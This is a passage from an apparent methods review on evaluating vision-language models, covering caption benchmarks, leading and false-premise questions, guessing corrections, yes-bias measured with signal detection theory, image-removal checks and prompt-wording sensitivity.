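In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested open requests and a list of aspects on the same pictures. The benchmark has 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The images come from four domains: everyday photographs, documents, online shopping pages and scenes a robot might work in. For each domain, the researchers wrote a two-level list of the information users might need, with 25 categories and 69 subcategories in all. They also removed questions a language model could answer without the picture.

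A multimodal model writes a caption for a picture. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers questions about the picture using only the caption. Most questions include the option "Cannot answer from the caption." A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer 0. "Cannot answer" earns 1/*K* + 0.05, where *K* is the number of real options. On a four-option question that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a random guess would earn on average. A caption that omits a fact therefore scores higher than one that misleads.

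GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the pictures. Accuracy was about 9 points lower when Qwen2.5-72B answered them from GPT-5's captions. The 98% is inflated because GPT-5 helped to write and check the questions. A question entered the benchmark without human review only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the recorded answer. Some of the 9-point drop may also come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading the captions rather than from gaps in them.

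Any score of this kind depends partly on who reads the caption. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced the reader with an image generator. It redraws the picture from the caption, and another model answers questions about the new version. They warn that their scores depend on the generator, the judge and the choice of questions.

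Still, the loss from picture to caption varies far too much between models for the reader to be its only cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the pictures, but 17.2 points apart when their captions replaced the pictures. CAPability found the same pattern with different pictures and a different marking method.

### What the list did to the captions

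Yang and colleagues gave 24 models four prompts. The "Simple" prompt is "Describe this image in detail", which is identical to CogBench's open prompt. "Short" asks for a very short caption, and "Long" asks for a very long, detailed one that is as comprehensive as possible. The "Taxonomy-Hinted" prompt asks the model to describe the image from a list of perspectives, such as "Attribute -> Color", and to skip any that don't apply.

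These are the scores of six models, averaged over the four domains:

| Model | Short | Simple | Long | List of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.7 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 60.9 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 65.3 |

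The scores for short captions are inflated because "cannot answer" earns partial credit. GPT-5's short captions led to correct answers for only about 38% of the questions.

The list lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 categories compared with the Long prompt, and the average change was −10.8 points. The drop varied widely between models. InternVL3.5-38B lost almost 15 points on the benchmark's score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost less than one and did slightly better with the list than with the Simple prompt. The drop also depended on the type of image. GPT-5 fell from 90.0 to 72.4 on documents but only from 90.3 to 86.9 on everyday photographs.

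Yang and colleagues suggest that models copy the format of the list and mention each heading without describing much under it, and they show one GPT-5 caption that does this. They also suggest that headings may push models to make up details. They didn't test either idea separately, but the published figures point more to missing details than to invented ones. When GPT-5 switched from the Long prompt to the list on documents, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 65.4%, while the share of "cannot answer" rose from 3.1% to 24.1%. So most of the lost answers were missing from the captions. Across all models and categories, accuracy fell by 10.8 points and the share of questions the reader answered fell by 8.8 points.

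Yang and colleagues instead think that "cannot answer" responses rose because the reader detected invented details and did not rely on them. That seems unlikely as a general explanation, because the reader never sees the picture and cannot tell a plausible invention from a fact unless the caption contradicts itself.

### What caption length explains

Longer responses may explain the gains in CogBench, and *CaptionQA* offers some evidence about the effect of length. Its captions averaged 22 words under the Short prompt, 356 under Simple, 510 under Long and 650 under the list. Accuracy rose by 33.8 points from Short to Simple, but by only 0.35 points from Simple to Long, even though captions became about 43% longer. No category changed by more than about two points between Simple and Long.

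Caption length matters a great deal at 20 words but hardly at all beyond about 350, at least for these questions. It can't explain why the list did worse, because the list produced the longest captions. Those captions contained fewer of the facts needed to answer the questions.

The gain from Short to Simple also varied by material, from 6 points in some categories of robot scene to more than 50 in some categories of document. Yang and colleagues infer that captions of robot scenes need better visual understanding than current models have. That explanation is hard to accept for GPT-5. Its published scores imply that it answered about 98% of the questions on robot scenes correctly when it had the picture, but its Simple captions contained correct answers to only 84% of them. Even allowing for its part in selecting the questions, GPT-5 seems to have left out a good deal that it could see.

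The flat *CaptionQA* results between 356 and 510 words don't rule out an effect of length on CogBench, where the word counts are unknown. If GPT-4o's open descriptions had 80 words and its directed ones 400, the extra length alone could have added a lot. *CaptionQA*'s questions are also mostly about visible details, and a model could write 500 words about the curtains, the plates and the cupboard doors without mentioning the theft.

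The Long prompt is a useful control because it asks for more text without naming any topics. An evaluator can run it alongside the Simple prompt and the list, and if the list beats both, naming the topics probably helped. The evaluator can also set the same word limit in every prompt, though models don't always keep to it. Cutting every answer off at the same number of words is less fair, because an answer that follows a list would lose its last topics.

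### Why a list helped on CogBench and hurt on CaptionQA

Giving GPT-4o a list of topics raised its score by almost 14 points on CogBench and lowered it by almost 10 on CaptionQA. Both tests used the same open prompt, so the opposite results must come from differences in the lists, the pictures or the marking, although the two teams may also have used different releases of GPT-4o.

The scoring rule is the easiest to check. CaptionQA gives partial credit for "cannot answer", which made the drop smaller. On documents, GPT-5's score fell by 17.7 points, while its accuracy, a plain count of right answers, fell by 23.7. CogBench doesn't penalize wrong inferences, which could have exaggerated the gain there, but that wouldn't explain why the list lowered results on CaptionQA.

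The kind of content probably also matters. CogBench scores conclusions, which an open description often leaves out, and this left a lot of room for improvement. The questions in CaptionQA are mostly about details that a long description already covers. Song and colleagues found that many of their models named fewer objects, which is consistent with the losses on CaptionQA. The two categories that improved with CaptionQA's list, the overall scene in photographs and the visual presentation of products, are fairly broad judgments, but they gained only 0.4 and 2.0 points. Other broad categories got worse, including people's actions and interactions and the task under way in a robot scene. The data are consistent with an advantage for high-level interpretation but don't establish one.

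The length of the list is a plausible cause, but neither study tested it. CogBench's prompt lists a handful of topics that together make up a story. CaptionQA has 15 to 22 subcategories per domain, and according to one passage of the paper, the prompt listed all 69. A model that works through 20 headings may write one line for each and leave out facts that don't fit under any of them.

Form-filling is also a conjecture. CAPability's prompt told models to write a paragraph and not to itemize, which might prevent form-filling, but Liu and colleagues did not test an open request alongside it. The number of answers under each topic could also matter. CogBench has about one relationship and nearly three events per picture, and the list helped far more with relationships than with events. That fits the idea that naming a topic helps most when there are only one or two things to say about it, but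 relationships and events also differ in other ways.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use the same pictures throughout, with a checklist of visible details and conclusions. Each model would receive a Long prompt with no topics, and lists of 4, 8 and 20 topics. Each list would be given twice, once with an instruction to write a paragraph and once with headings allowed. If the short lists raised the score for conclusions and the 20-topic lists lowered it, the number of topics would be the likely cause. If the losses disappeared whenever the model wrote a paragraph, the likely cause would be form-filling.

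### Which form to use

An open request, worded as an ordinary user might type it, is the right choice for finding out what information a model will give such a user. The score then describes what the model tends to include in its responses to that request. An omission should count against the model only if users would need the information without knowing to ask for it, such as the fact that a child is about to fall off a stool.

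Single questions are better for finding out whether a model can reach a particular conclusion. Open-ended questions are better than multiple choice where someone can mark the answers reliably. CAPability's results on style are a reason to keep the captions as well, since a model may describe something correctly and still fail the question about it.

A list makes sense when there are too many pictures for separate questions and the topics are few. Four to eight topics seems sensible, although that is a guess based on two studies. Each topic should have only one or two answers per picture, and the prompt should ask for connected prose. The evaluator should also mark some details that the list doesn't mention, because otherwise she won't notice if the list makes the model leave them out.

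Anyone choosing between these forms should measure precision as well as coverage, as the August 2026 benchmark *CAPEval* does for captions. A list of aspects that raises coverage and lowers precision may still be worth using for a search tool, where someone will check the results, but not for describing pictures to a blind person.

Evaluators can run a small pilot instead of relying on another benchmark's result. Yang and colleagues found that 30 to 50 pictures per domain, with about 50 questions each, were enough to reproduce their ranking of models almost exactly. A comparison of prompts may need more, particularly if the difference is small. But a sample of that size would reveal a loss as large as GPT-5's on documents before the evaluator used a list of aspects for the whole test.

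## Checking that the question does not supply the answer

A directed prompt can raise a model's score without revealing an ability. If the question is "Why is the boy hiding the cookies from his mother?", a model could answer "so that he doesn't get into trouble" and be marked correct even if it had extracted almost nothing from the picture.

A model can also get the right answer by luck, by answering "yes" to nearly every question, or by using general information about children and kitchens instead of the picture, and each of these possibilities needs a separate check.

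### Questions that assume what they ask about

A neutral question leaves open whether the thing is there, as in "What, if anything, are the children hiding?" Two experiments from 2026 show how much this matters by comparing neutral questions about an absent object with questions that assume the same object is there.

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) wrote four questions for each of several thousand photographs. For a baseball scene, they asked whether it contained a bat (it did), a statue (it didn't) and a baseball cap (it didn't, though one would be likely there). Then they asked which logo was on the batter's cap, a loaded question that falsely assumes the cap is there. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly said that the likely object was absent in 81.5% of cases, and rejected the false assumption in 64.8% of the loaded questions. For the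 older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 54.6% and 6.3%. So for at least 48% of the pictures, LLaVA-1.5 correctly said the object was absent when asked neutrally, but didn't reject the false assumption when asked the loaded question.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, used 258 photographs and chose absent objects that look like something present, such as a magazine where the picture shows a newspaper. Average accuracy was 77.8% for "Is the magazine in the image?" and 43.5% for questions about where the magazine was. This drop probably overstates the problem. Someone who asks about "the magazine" next to a newspaper may just be using the wrong word, and a helpful listener would answer anyway. That excuse doesn't work for a cap that resembles nothing in the picture. (People are suggestible too. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that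 a question about an absent object makes witnesses likelier to report having seen it.)

Training may encourage models to accept such premises. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points to a training set in which every question concerns an object that is in the picture, so training on it never requires a model to reject a false premise.

Besides wording the question neutrally, an evaluator can test it on matched pictures. For the Cookie Theft drawing, the evaluator could prepare a second version in which the mother is handing the boy the cookies, with everything else unchanged. If the model still answers that he is hiding them, its original answer is very little evidence that it understood the drawing. The second picture should differ only in the thing asked about, because otherwise the model could tell the two apart by some other detail.

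### Guessing among the options

The correction for guessing on CAPability's counting questions works for any number of options. If a model scores *p* on questions with *n* options, the share that it really knows is

*k* = (*p* − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*).

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4o's score on CogBench's four-option questions from 77.1% to (0.771 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 69.5%. GPT-4o would score 77.1% if it answered about 1,790 of the 2,577 questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the other 787, getting 197 of those right. The same correction lowers the five volunteers' score from 95.3% to 93.7%, so the gap between them and GPT-4o widens from 18 points to 24.

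The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among all four options when it cannot identify the answer. If it could always rule out two of them as implausible, it would guess between the other two, and the same 77.1% would mean that it identified only 54% of the answers without guessing. The true figure depends on how plausible the wrong options are. The correction also doesn't account for the hint that the right option gives, and it lowers GPT-4o's 83.7% on next events only to 78%.

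The order of the options can also distort scores. A model may favour a particular letter, which helps it if the right answer often has that letter. Presenting each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, removes this advantage, and a model that always picks A then scores exactly 25%. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), shuffling the options changed far more answers than rewording the question did. However, shuffling cannot detect answers that come from general knowledge, because a model that picks the most plausible-sounding option will pick it in any position.

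### Saying yes to everything

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, the standard test for a bias towards answering "yes". It has six questions about each of 500 photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half name absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the objects most common in the whole collection, or from objects that usually appear alongside things in the picture.

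Among the 2023 models, LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version of the test, and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to nearly all of them. MultiModal-GPT therefore found every object that was present, but its accuracy was 50%. It would have scored 100% on a test limited to those objects.

The hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* separate these cases. *H* is the share of "yes" answers when the thing is there, and *F* is the share when it isn't. Li and colleagues' figures imply that InstructBLIP, their best model, had a hit rate of about 93% in all three versions, while its false-alarm rate rose from 16% for random absent objects to 45% for objects that usually accompany the rest of the scene. A test should therefore ask about plausible absent objects, because implausible ones are easy to reject.

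However, yes-bias depends on the model and on how its answers are read. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a successor to LLaVA, said "yes" to only 45% of the questions in the hardest version. They also found that software can create a yes-bias. Some programs compare the scores of two tokens, one for "yes" and one for "no", instead of reading the model's written answer. Jayakumar and Thilak examined a pair of tokens that this model never produced at that point in the text. Scoring the same responses with that pair raised the hit rate from 78% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 12% to 56%.

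The direction of the bias varies as well. In *H-POPE* (2024), models leaned towards "yes" when asked whether an object existed and mostly towards "no" when asked about its attributes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models working with text alone leaned towards "no". An evaluator has to measure the bias for the model and questions being used, which means including enough questions whose right answer is "no".

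### When hits and false alarms rise together

The same two rates can be used for descriptions if a mention counts as "yes". Suppose an evaluator has 100 pictures in which someone is deceiving someone else and 100 matched pictures without deception. She gives the model an open prompt, then a directed one that asks it to cover any secrets or deception. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Deception reported where there is some (hits) | Deception reported where there is none (false alarms) | Pictures judged correctly |
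|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 31 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 62% |
| Directed prompt | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 67% |

The directed prompt raises recall, the measure used in CogBench, by 53 points. But it also leads the model to find deception in half of the pictures that contain none, and recall does not count these errors.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, splits such results into two parts. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of picture apart. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence it takes before the observer says "yes". The formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

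*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. For the open prompt, *d*′ = −0.50 − (−1.48) = 0.98. For the directed prompt, *d*′ = 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. Sensitivity hasn't changed, but the criterion has fallen from 0.99 to −0.50, which means the model reports deception on much weaker evidence. If the directed prompt had produced 84 hits and 20 false alarms, *d*′ would have risen to 1.84, and the evaluator could say the prompt had brought out a better ability to recognize deception.

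Overall accuracy would not have settled this, since it rose by five points although sensitivity did not improve. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) warns of the same effect in judging damage to buildings. On a benchmark with many positive cases, a looser criterion can raise accuracy even if the model gets worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a *d*′ of 1 with 69% accuracy on a balanced test and a *d*′ of 2 with 84%. It adds half a case to each count and one to each total, because *z* would otherwise be infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%.

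The calculation assumes that the evidence in both kinds of picture follows bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true. The text-only experiments in *Represented but misread* (2026) give some support for using it on language models, since changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and *d*′ by only 0.16. An evaluator who has access to the model's own probabilities can avoid the assumption. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) plots every combination of hits and false alarms that changing the threshold alone would give, and counts a method as a real improvement only if it beats that curve.

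### Parts that ought to be there

General knowledge can also override what a picture shows, even when the model has the picture. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) took photographs of familiar things and edited out an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines. People checked every edit and kept 118 pictures. Ten models then classified the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

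The models answered that the part was visible in 93% to 98% of cases with the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" in only 44% to 75% of cases with the edited ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worst. Tools for cropping and enhancing the pictures made little difference. An evaluator using only the originals would have rated every model nearly perfect.

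High scores are easier to get on the original photographs than on the edited ones, because two of the three options count as correct for an original and only one for an edited photograph. Random answers would score 67% and 33%. Treating both "visible" options as "yes" also changes the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher false-alarm rate than GPT-4o (56% against 42%), but it also had more hits, and its *d*′ was higher (2.0 against 1.7). Most of its false alarms were "hard to see" answers, and it chose "clearly visible" less often than any other model. With 118 pictures these differences are too small to rely on, and Guo and colleagues offer the test as evidence that the problem exists, not as a ranking. They also chose parts that are almost never missing in real life, and models presumably do better when an absence is less strange.

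### Running the test without the picture

The most direct way to check whether a model is answering from general knowledge is to send the same question without the picture. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 questions that only make sense with an image, and counted an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. Models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For example, when asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro replied that there were ninety-eight people. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, raised the mirage rate above 90% for most models.

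A confident description of a missing picture inflates a score only if it happens to be right. Asadi and colleagues therefore also tested four models on six established benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with pictures.

Part of that is chance. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 70% with pictures and tosses a coin without them keeps 71% of its accuracy while knowing nothing. The counts for MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, allow a correction. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71%. After subtracting the 20 points that guessing would earn from both scores, it kept 57%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% and 32.1%, and the same correction takes its share from 47% to 25%. Both models benefit from the text, but GPT-5.1's score says much less about its ability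 to interpret microscope images. (Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. By these counts, that isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where the gain was 36.7 points.)

The wording of the prompt affects the result of this check. With the images removed from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university subjects, GPT-5.1 scored lower in 23 of 30 categories and higher in five when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model acting as though it had an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess, although they haven't shown how. Either way, asking a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image. Song and colleagues used ChatGPT to help find CogBench questions that didn't need the picture, but a GPT-4o score with the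 pictures removed would be better evidence that none were left.

In a second run, the prompt should state that the model may decline to answer, because, as *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) points out, a model that never abstains may have been given no indication that abstaining was allowed. Results then vary widely between models. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the pictures for 1,000 questions with black rectangles. Qwen3-VL models refused to answer at least 93% of the time, while Pixtral-12B gave a definite answer to 72% of the questions.

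Replacing the picture with a wrong one is a harder test than removing it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used a black image, an image from an unrelated field and a different image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The ten models they tested answered as though the useless image were the right one 45% to 88% of the time. Training the models to decline cut this to between 3% and 18%, and the remaining errors were mostly on images of the right kind. Across four training runs, however, one model also refused 3.5% to 25% of questions that had a good picture, so a low mirage rate isn't enough by itself.

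Questions may give away their answers even if a particular model fails to answer them without the picture. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends a similar check before a benchmark is released, in which designers train a model on the text of some of the questions and test how well it answers the rest.

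It is less clear what to do with the compromised questions. Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. In MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score on those fell to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The rule is too strict, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so many deletions must have been due to luck. The remaining questions also over-represent those whose wording leads the models towards a wrong option. Asadi and colleagues accept that the reduced scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering. A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one, so for measuring one model it seems better to keep all the questions and report the scores with and without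 the image.

### When a cue is fair

One objection to removing cues from test questions is that real users give cues too, so a test without any measures something nobody needs. A doctor who asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture names the fracture, and a blind person who asks whether the milk is out of date has already said that there is milk. The objection is partly right, because a score from cued questions is good evidence of how well the model serves users who supply the same cue.

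Users are sometimes wrong, so a realistic test needs cases where the cue is false. *GeoContext* (2026) tests false claims about where a photograph was taken, and measures how often a model confirms them at different distances from the true location.

Whether a cue helps also depends on how often users are wrong. In the invented example about deception, if people ask about deception only when they have good reason, and nine pictures out of ten contain it, the directed prompt is right 81% of the time and the open prompt 37%. If only one picture out of ten contains deception, the figures are 53% and 87%. The model's sensitivity is the same in all four cases. An evaluator who defends a cue by appealing to real use should therefore check in real requests how often the thing users ask about is there.

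## Repeating the test with other wordings and answer formats

If an evaluator uses only one open request and one directed request, the gap between the two scores may depend on how those requests are worded. GPT-4o named far more relationships after CogBench's directed prompt than after "Describe this image in detail", but "Tell me about this picture" might have elicited some of the missing ones. To find out, the evaluator has to test several wordings of each request on the same pictures.

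### Asking the same thing differently

The extra wordings are only useful if they mean the same thing. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of how sensitive language models are to prompts, calls such variations intent-preserving. "How is the woman related to the children?" and "What is the relationship between the woman and the children?" differ only in form. "Is the woman the children's mother?" has a different meaning because it gives the model an answer to confirm, so a model that does better on that question isn't being inconsistent.

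Small changes in wording can also change what an open request means. "Describe what you see" could be a request for a list of objects, while the clinicians' "Tell me everything you see going on" suggests a description of events. One way to check is to show both wordings to a few people and ask what a complete answer to each would contain. If their answers differ between the wordings, the two belong in separate tests.

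Answer formats need the same care. Unlike "Reply only with the letter", the instruction "End your reply with the letter" leaves room for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer.

### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, wrote 61 prompts for multiple-choice questions and tried them on ten models from 2024, including two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from the benchmarks MMStar (1,500 questions about single images), MMMU-Pro (1,730 questions on university subjects) and MVBench (4,000 questions about videos). The two proprietary models answered only 100 of the MVBench questions. The baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts changed the option labels, misspelled the instruction, promised a $100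 tip or threatened a penalty.

They report that accuracy shifted by up to 15% for certain prompts and models. Because developers often publish the result of a carefully chosen prompt, they summarize each model by a trimmed mean. This sorts the *N* scores, drops the *k* lowest and the *k* highest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = sum of the remaining scores ÷ (*N* − 2*k*).

Here *k* is 10% of *N*, rounded. Two of the 61 prompts are only for videos, so on MMMU-Pro *N* is 59, *k* is 6 and 47 scores remain.

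On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% under the baseline prompt but trailed it by 57.0% to 57.8% on the trimmed mean. With 1,730 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a different set of similar questions would typically shift it by about that much. The 4.8-point lead is therefore fairly convincing, but the 0.8-point deficit is not, so the change looks more like a lost lead than a reversal. Averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because every prompt uses the same questions.

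Ismithdeen and colleagues also publish the individual scores, which show where the lead disappeared. Eleven of the prompts, the baseline and ten variants, make the same request. The variants change only its form: the option labels, the headings, the position of the instruction, the spelling, the grammar, the capitals and the punctuation. Five other prompts let the model reason before it answers. The table compares these groups on MMMU-Pro and adds the open model InternVL2.5-38B.

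| Prompts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request (11): mean | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| Same request: standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Same request: range | 52.2–57.0 | 55.3–59.5 | 58.3–59.9 |
| Room to reason (5): mean | 66.4 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Room to reason: range | 64.6–68.0 | 64.1–65.9 | 52.9–58.8 |
| "Act as a careless student" (1) | 39.6 | 18.3 | 54.7 |

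Gemini beat GPT-4o under all 11 versions of the same request, once by only 0.1 points, but lost to it under all five prompts that allowed reasoning. The ranking of the three models by average score reversed between the two groups of prompts. Rewording the request changed the two proprietary models' scores by a few points, whereas allowing them to reason raised GPT-4o's by about 12 points and Gemini's by about 7.

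The trimmed mean hides this, because the five prompts that allow reasoning produced the five highest scores for both proprietary models and therefore drop out. GPT-4o caught up under the other 43 prompts, about three quarters of which favoured it. Most of those add something to the request. One states that option C was correct for 70% of similar questions, and another tells the model to rely entirely on the question and the options, which amounts to ignoring the picture. An average over such a collection depends on what its designers happened to include, with or without trimming. (GPT-4o's ordinary mean is 57.9% and Gemini's is about 56.8%, so trimming hardly matters here.)

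The careless-student prompt, an extreme case, describes the model as often overlooking visual details and making frequent mistakes. With this prompt, Gemini scored 18.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while InternVL2.5-38B lost less than five points from its baseline. Gemini's low score is not evidence that it understood the pictures less well, because the prompt amounted more or less to an instruction to answer wrongly. InternVL2.5-38B's score may have changed little only because the model ignored that instruction.

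Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing, probably because their developers trained them more heavily to follow instructions. Since a model that follows instructions well should vary across such a mixed set of prompts, they also compared helpful, neutral and misleading prompts separately, and found the same pattern in each group. The proprietary models' scores also varied more across the 11 versions of the same request, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.4 against 0.4 for InternVL2.5-38B. But the largest effects involve more than phrasing. GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond only with the letter and 66.2% when told to end its response with a line containing the letter. The first instruction stops the model from working through the problem in writing, although Ismithdeen and colleagues describe the difference in the expected answer as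 very slight.

The comparison between models has a flaw too. Dollar signs in prompts made GPT-4o refuse more often, so the researchers removed them from its prompts. They also left its refusals out of the accuracy calculation, so its scores may cover slightly fewer questions than Gemini's.

### Prompts that request reasoning

Reasoning does not help with every kind of question. Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ActionLens*, tested whether models can tell who is doing what in short film clips. They used multiple-choice questions of five kinds, and coloured boxes marked the people in question. On a subset of 1,194 questions, three open models answered directly, after a request to think step by step, and after a request to make a plan and then solve the problem. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B:

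| Kind of question | Number | Direct | Step by step | Plan and solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How one person's action changes | 194 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 58.8 |
| What one of two people is doing | 250 | 70.0 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Which two things a person is doing at once | 250 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 72.8 |
| How two people are interacting | 250 | 76.4 | 60.8 | 39.6 |
| Who is watching someone | 250 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
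| All | 1,194 | 65.9 | 62.9 | 56.2 |

With plan-and-solve, the model answered 116 fewer questions correctly overall. It lost 92 on questions about interactions and gained 16 on questions about gaze. The gaze gain is small for 250 questions, but gaze scores rose for all three models under both reasoning prompts, so luck is a less likely explanation. The small model InternVL3.5-4B improved slightly overall, from 51.8% to 53.5%. Reporting one total under one prompt would have hidden most of these differences.

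The prompts also differed in their output limits, which were 16 tokens for direct answers and 512 for reasoning. Faure and colleagues report that the software extracted a valid option letter from every response, so missing answers can't explain the fall. But if a response reached 512 tokens before the model had finished, the software could have extracted a letter from the unfinished reasoning instead of a final answer. The interaction questions seem especially prone to this because each option describes what two people are doing, so the reasoning has more to cover.

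Faure and colleagues don't report how many responses reached the token limit. Rerunning both kinds of prompt with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how much of the drop remains. The reasoning itself may also contribute to the drop, perhaps because a chain of thought changes how information from the picture affects the answer.

Neither study supports a general rule for or against asking models to reason. The gains in *Promptception* came from proprietary models from 2024 answering university questions, and the losses in *ActionLens* came mostly from Qwen3.5 models judging interactions. For a test of relationships and motives, an evaluator would have to try prompts with and without a request for reasoning and report the results separately.

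### Marks drawn on the picture

Part of a prompt can be in the picture. Instead of writing "the boy on the stool", an evaluator can draw a red circle around him and ask what the circled person is doing. The colour and shape of the mark sometimes affect the answer, though they shouldn't.

In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 16 variants of a small red circle and its label. The models had to judge which of two marked points was closer to the camera, or which point in one picture corresponded to a marked point in another. Changing the marks moved accuracy by up to 21%, and no style was best for every model. The size of the mark and the position of its label generally mattered more than its colour or shape.

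They also showed how someone could exploit this on the depth questions of BLINK, an established benchmark. The open model InternVL3-8B ranked fourth with the standard mark, scoring 76.5%. It fell to eighth with square marks (63.5%) and rose to third with a larger label (77.6%), ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The effect of the square marks is more impressive than that of the larger label. All the published scores are multiples of 1/85, which implies a test of 85 questions. InternVL3-8B gave 11 fewer correct answers with the square marks. With the larger label, it gave one more and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one fewer, which was enough to change their order. When Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from larger collections, the ranking on these small tests often changed even though the marks stayed the same.

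To separate the effect of the marks from the choice of questions, the researchers resampled the questions, much as an evaluator would resample CogBench's pictures, and compared two marks on each sample. They counted an effect as significant if the middle 95% of the differences excluded zero. Every model had at least one mark with a significant effect. That alone is weak evidence, because with 16 independent comparisons and no real effects, a model would still have a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The largest swings are much harder to attribute to chance.

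Even invisible changes to the pictures affected the depth test. Saving them at different JPEG compression levels changed several ranks on BLINK but caused only one change of order on MME, which depends more on general knowledge. Results about marks may therefore not apply to questions about a whole scene, such as why the children are reaching for the jar. An evaluator should still keep the compression and resolution fixed, because this takes no extra work.

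*ActionLens* compared three ways of identifying the same person. InternVL3.5-8B correctly answered 58.7% of questions about one person's action when a coloured box followed the person through the clip, 52.7% when given a description such as "leftmost person", and 39.5% when given the coordinates of a box. These formats also differ in how much they reveal, because the moving box shows where the person is throughout the clip, whereas the description and the coordinates apply only to its midpoint. The description and the coordinates give more similar information, and all five models that Faure and colleagues tested did better with the description, by 5.6 to 13.3 points. A low score with coordinates could mean that a model is bad at reading coordinates, so an evaluator should try ordinary words before concluding that the model can't follow a person.

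### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported for language models comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models text-only questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, without reading its response. This can fail when a prompt leads the model to begin its response unexpectedly, much as the wrong pair of tokens distorted scores on the yes-or-no test POPE.

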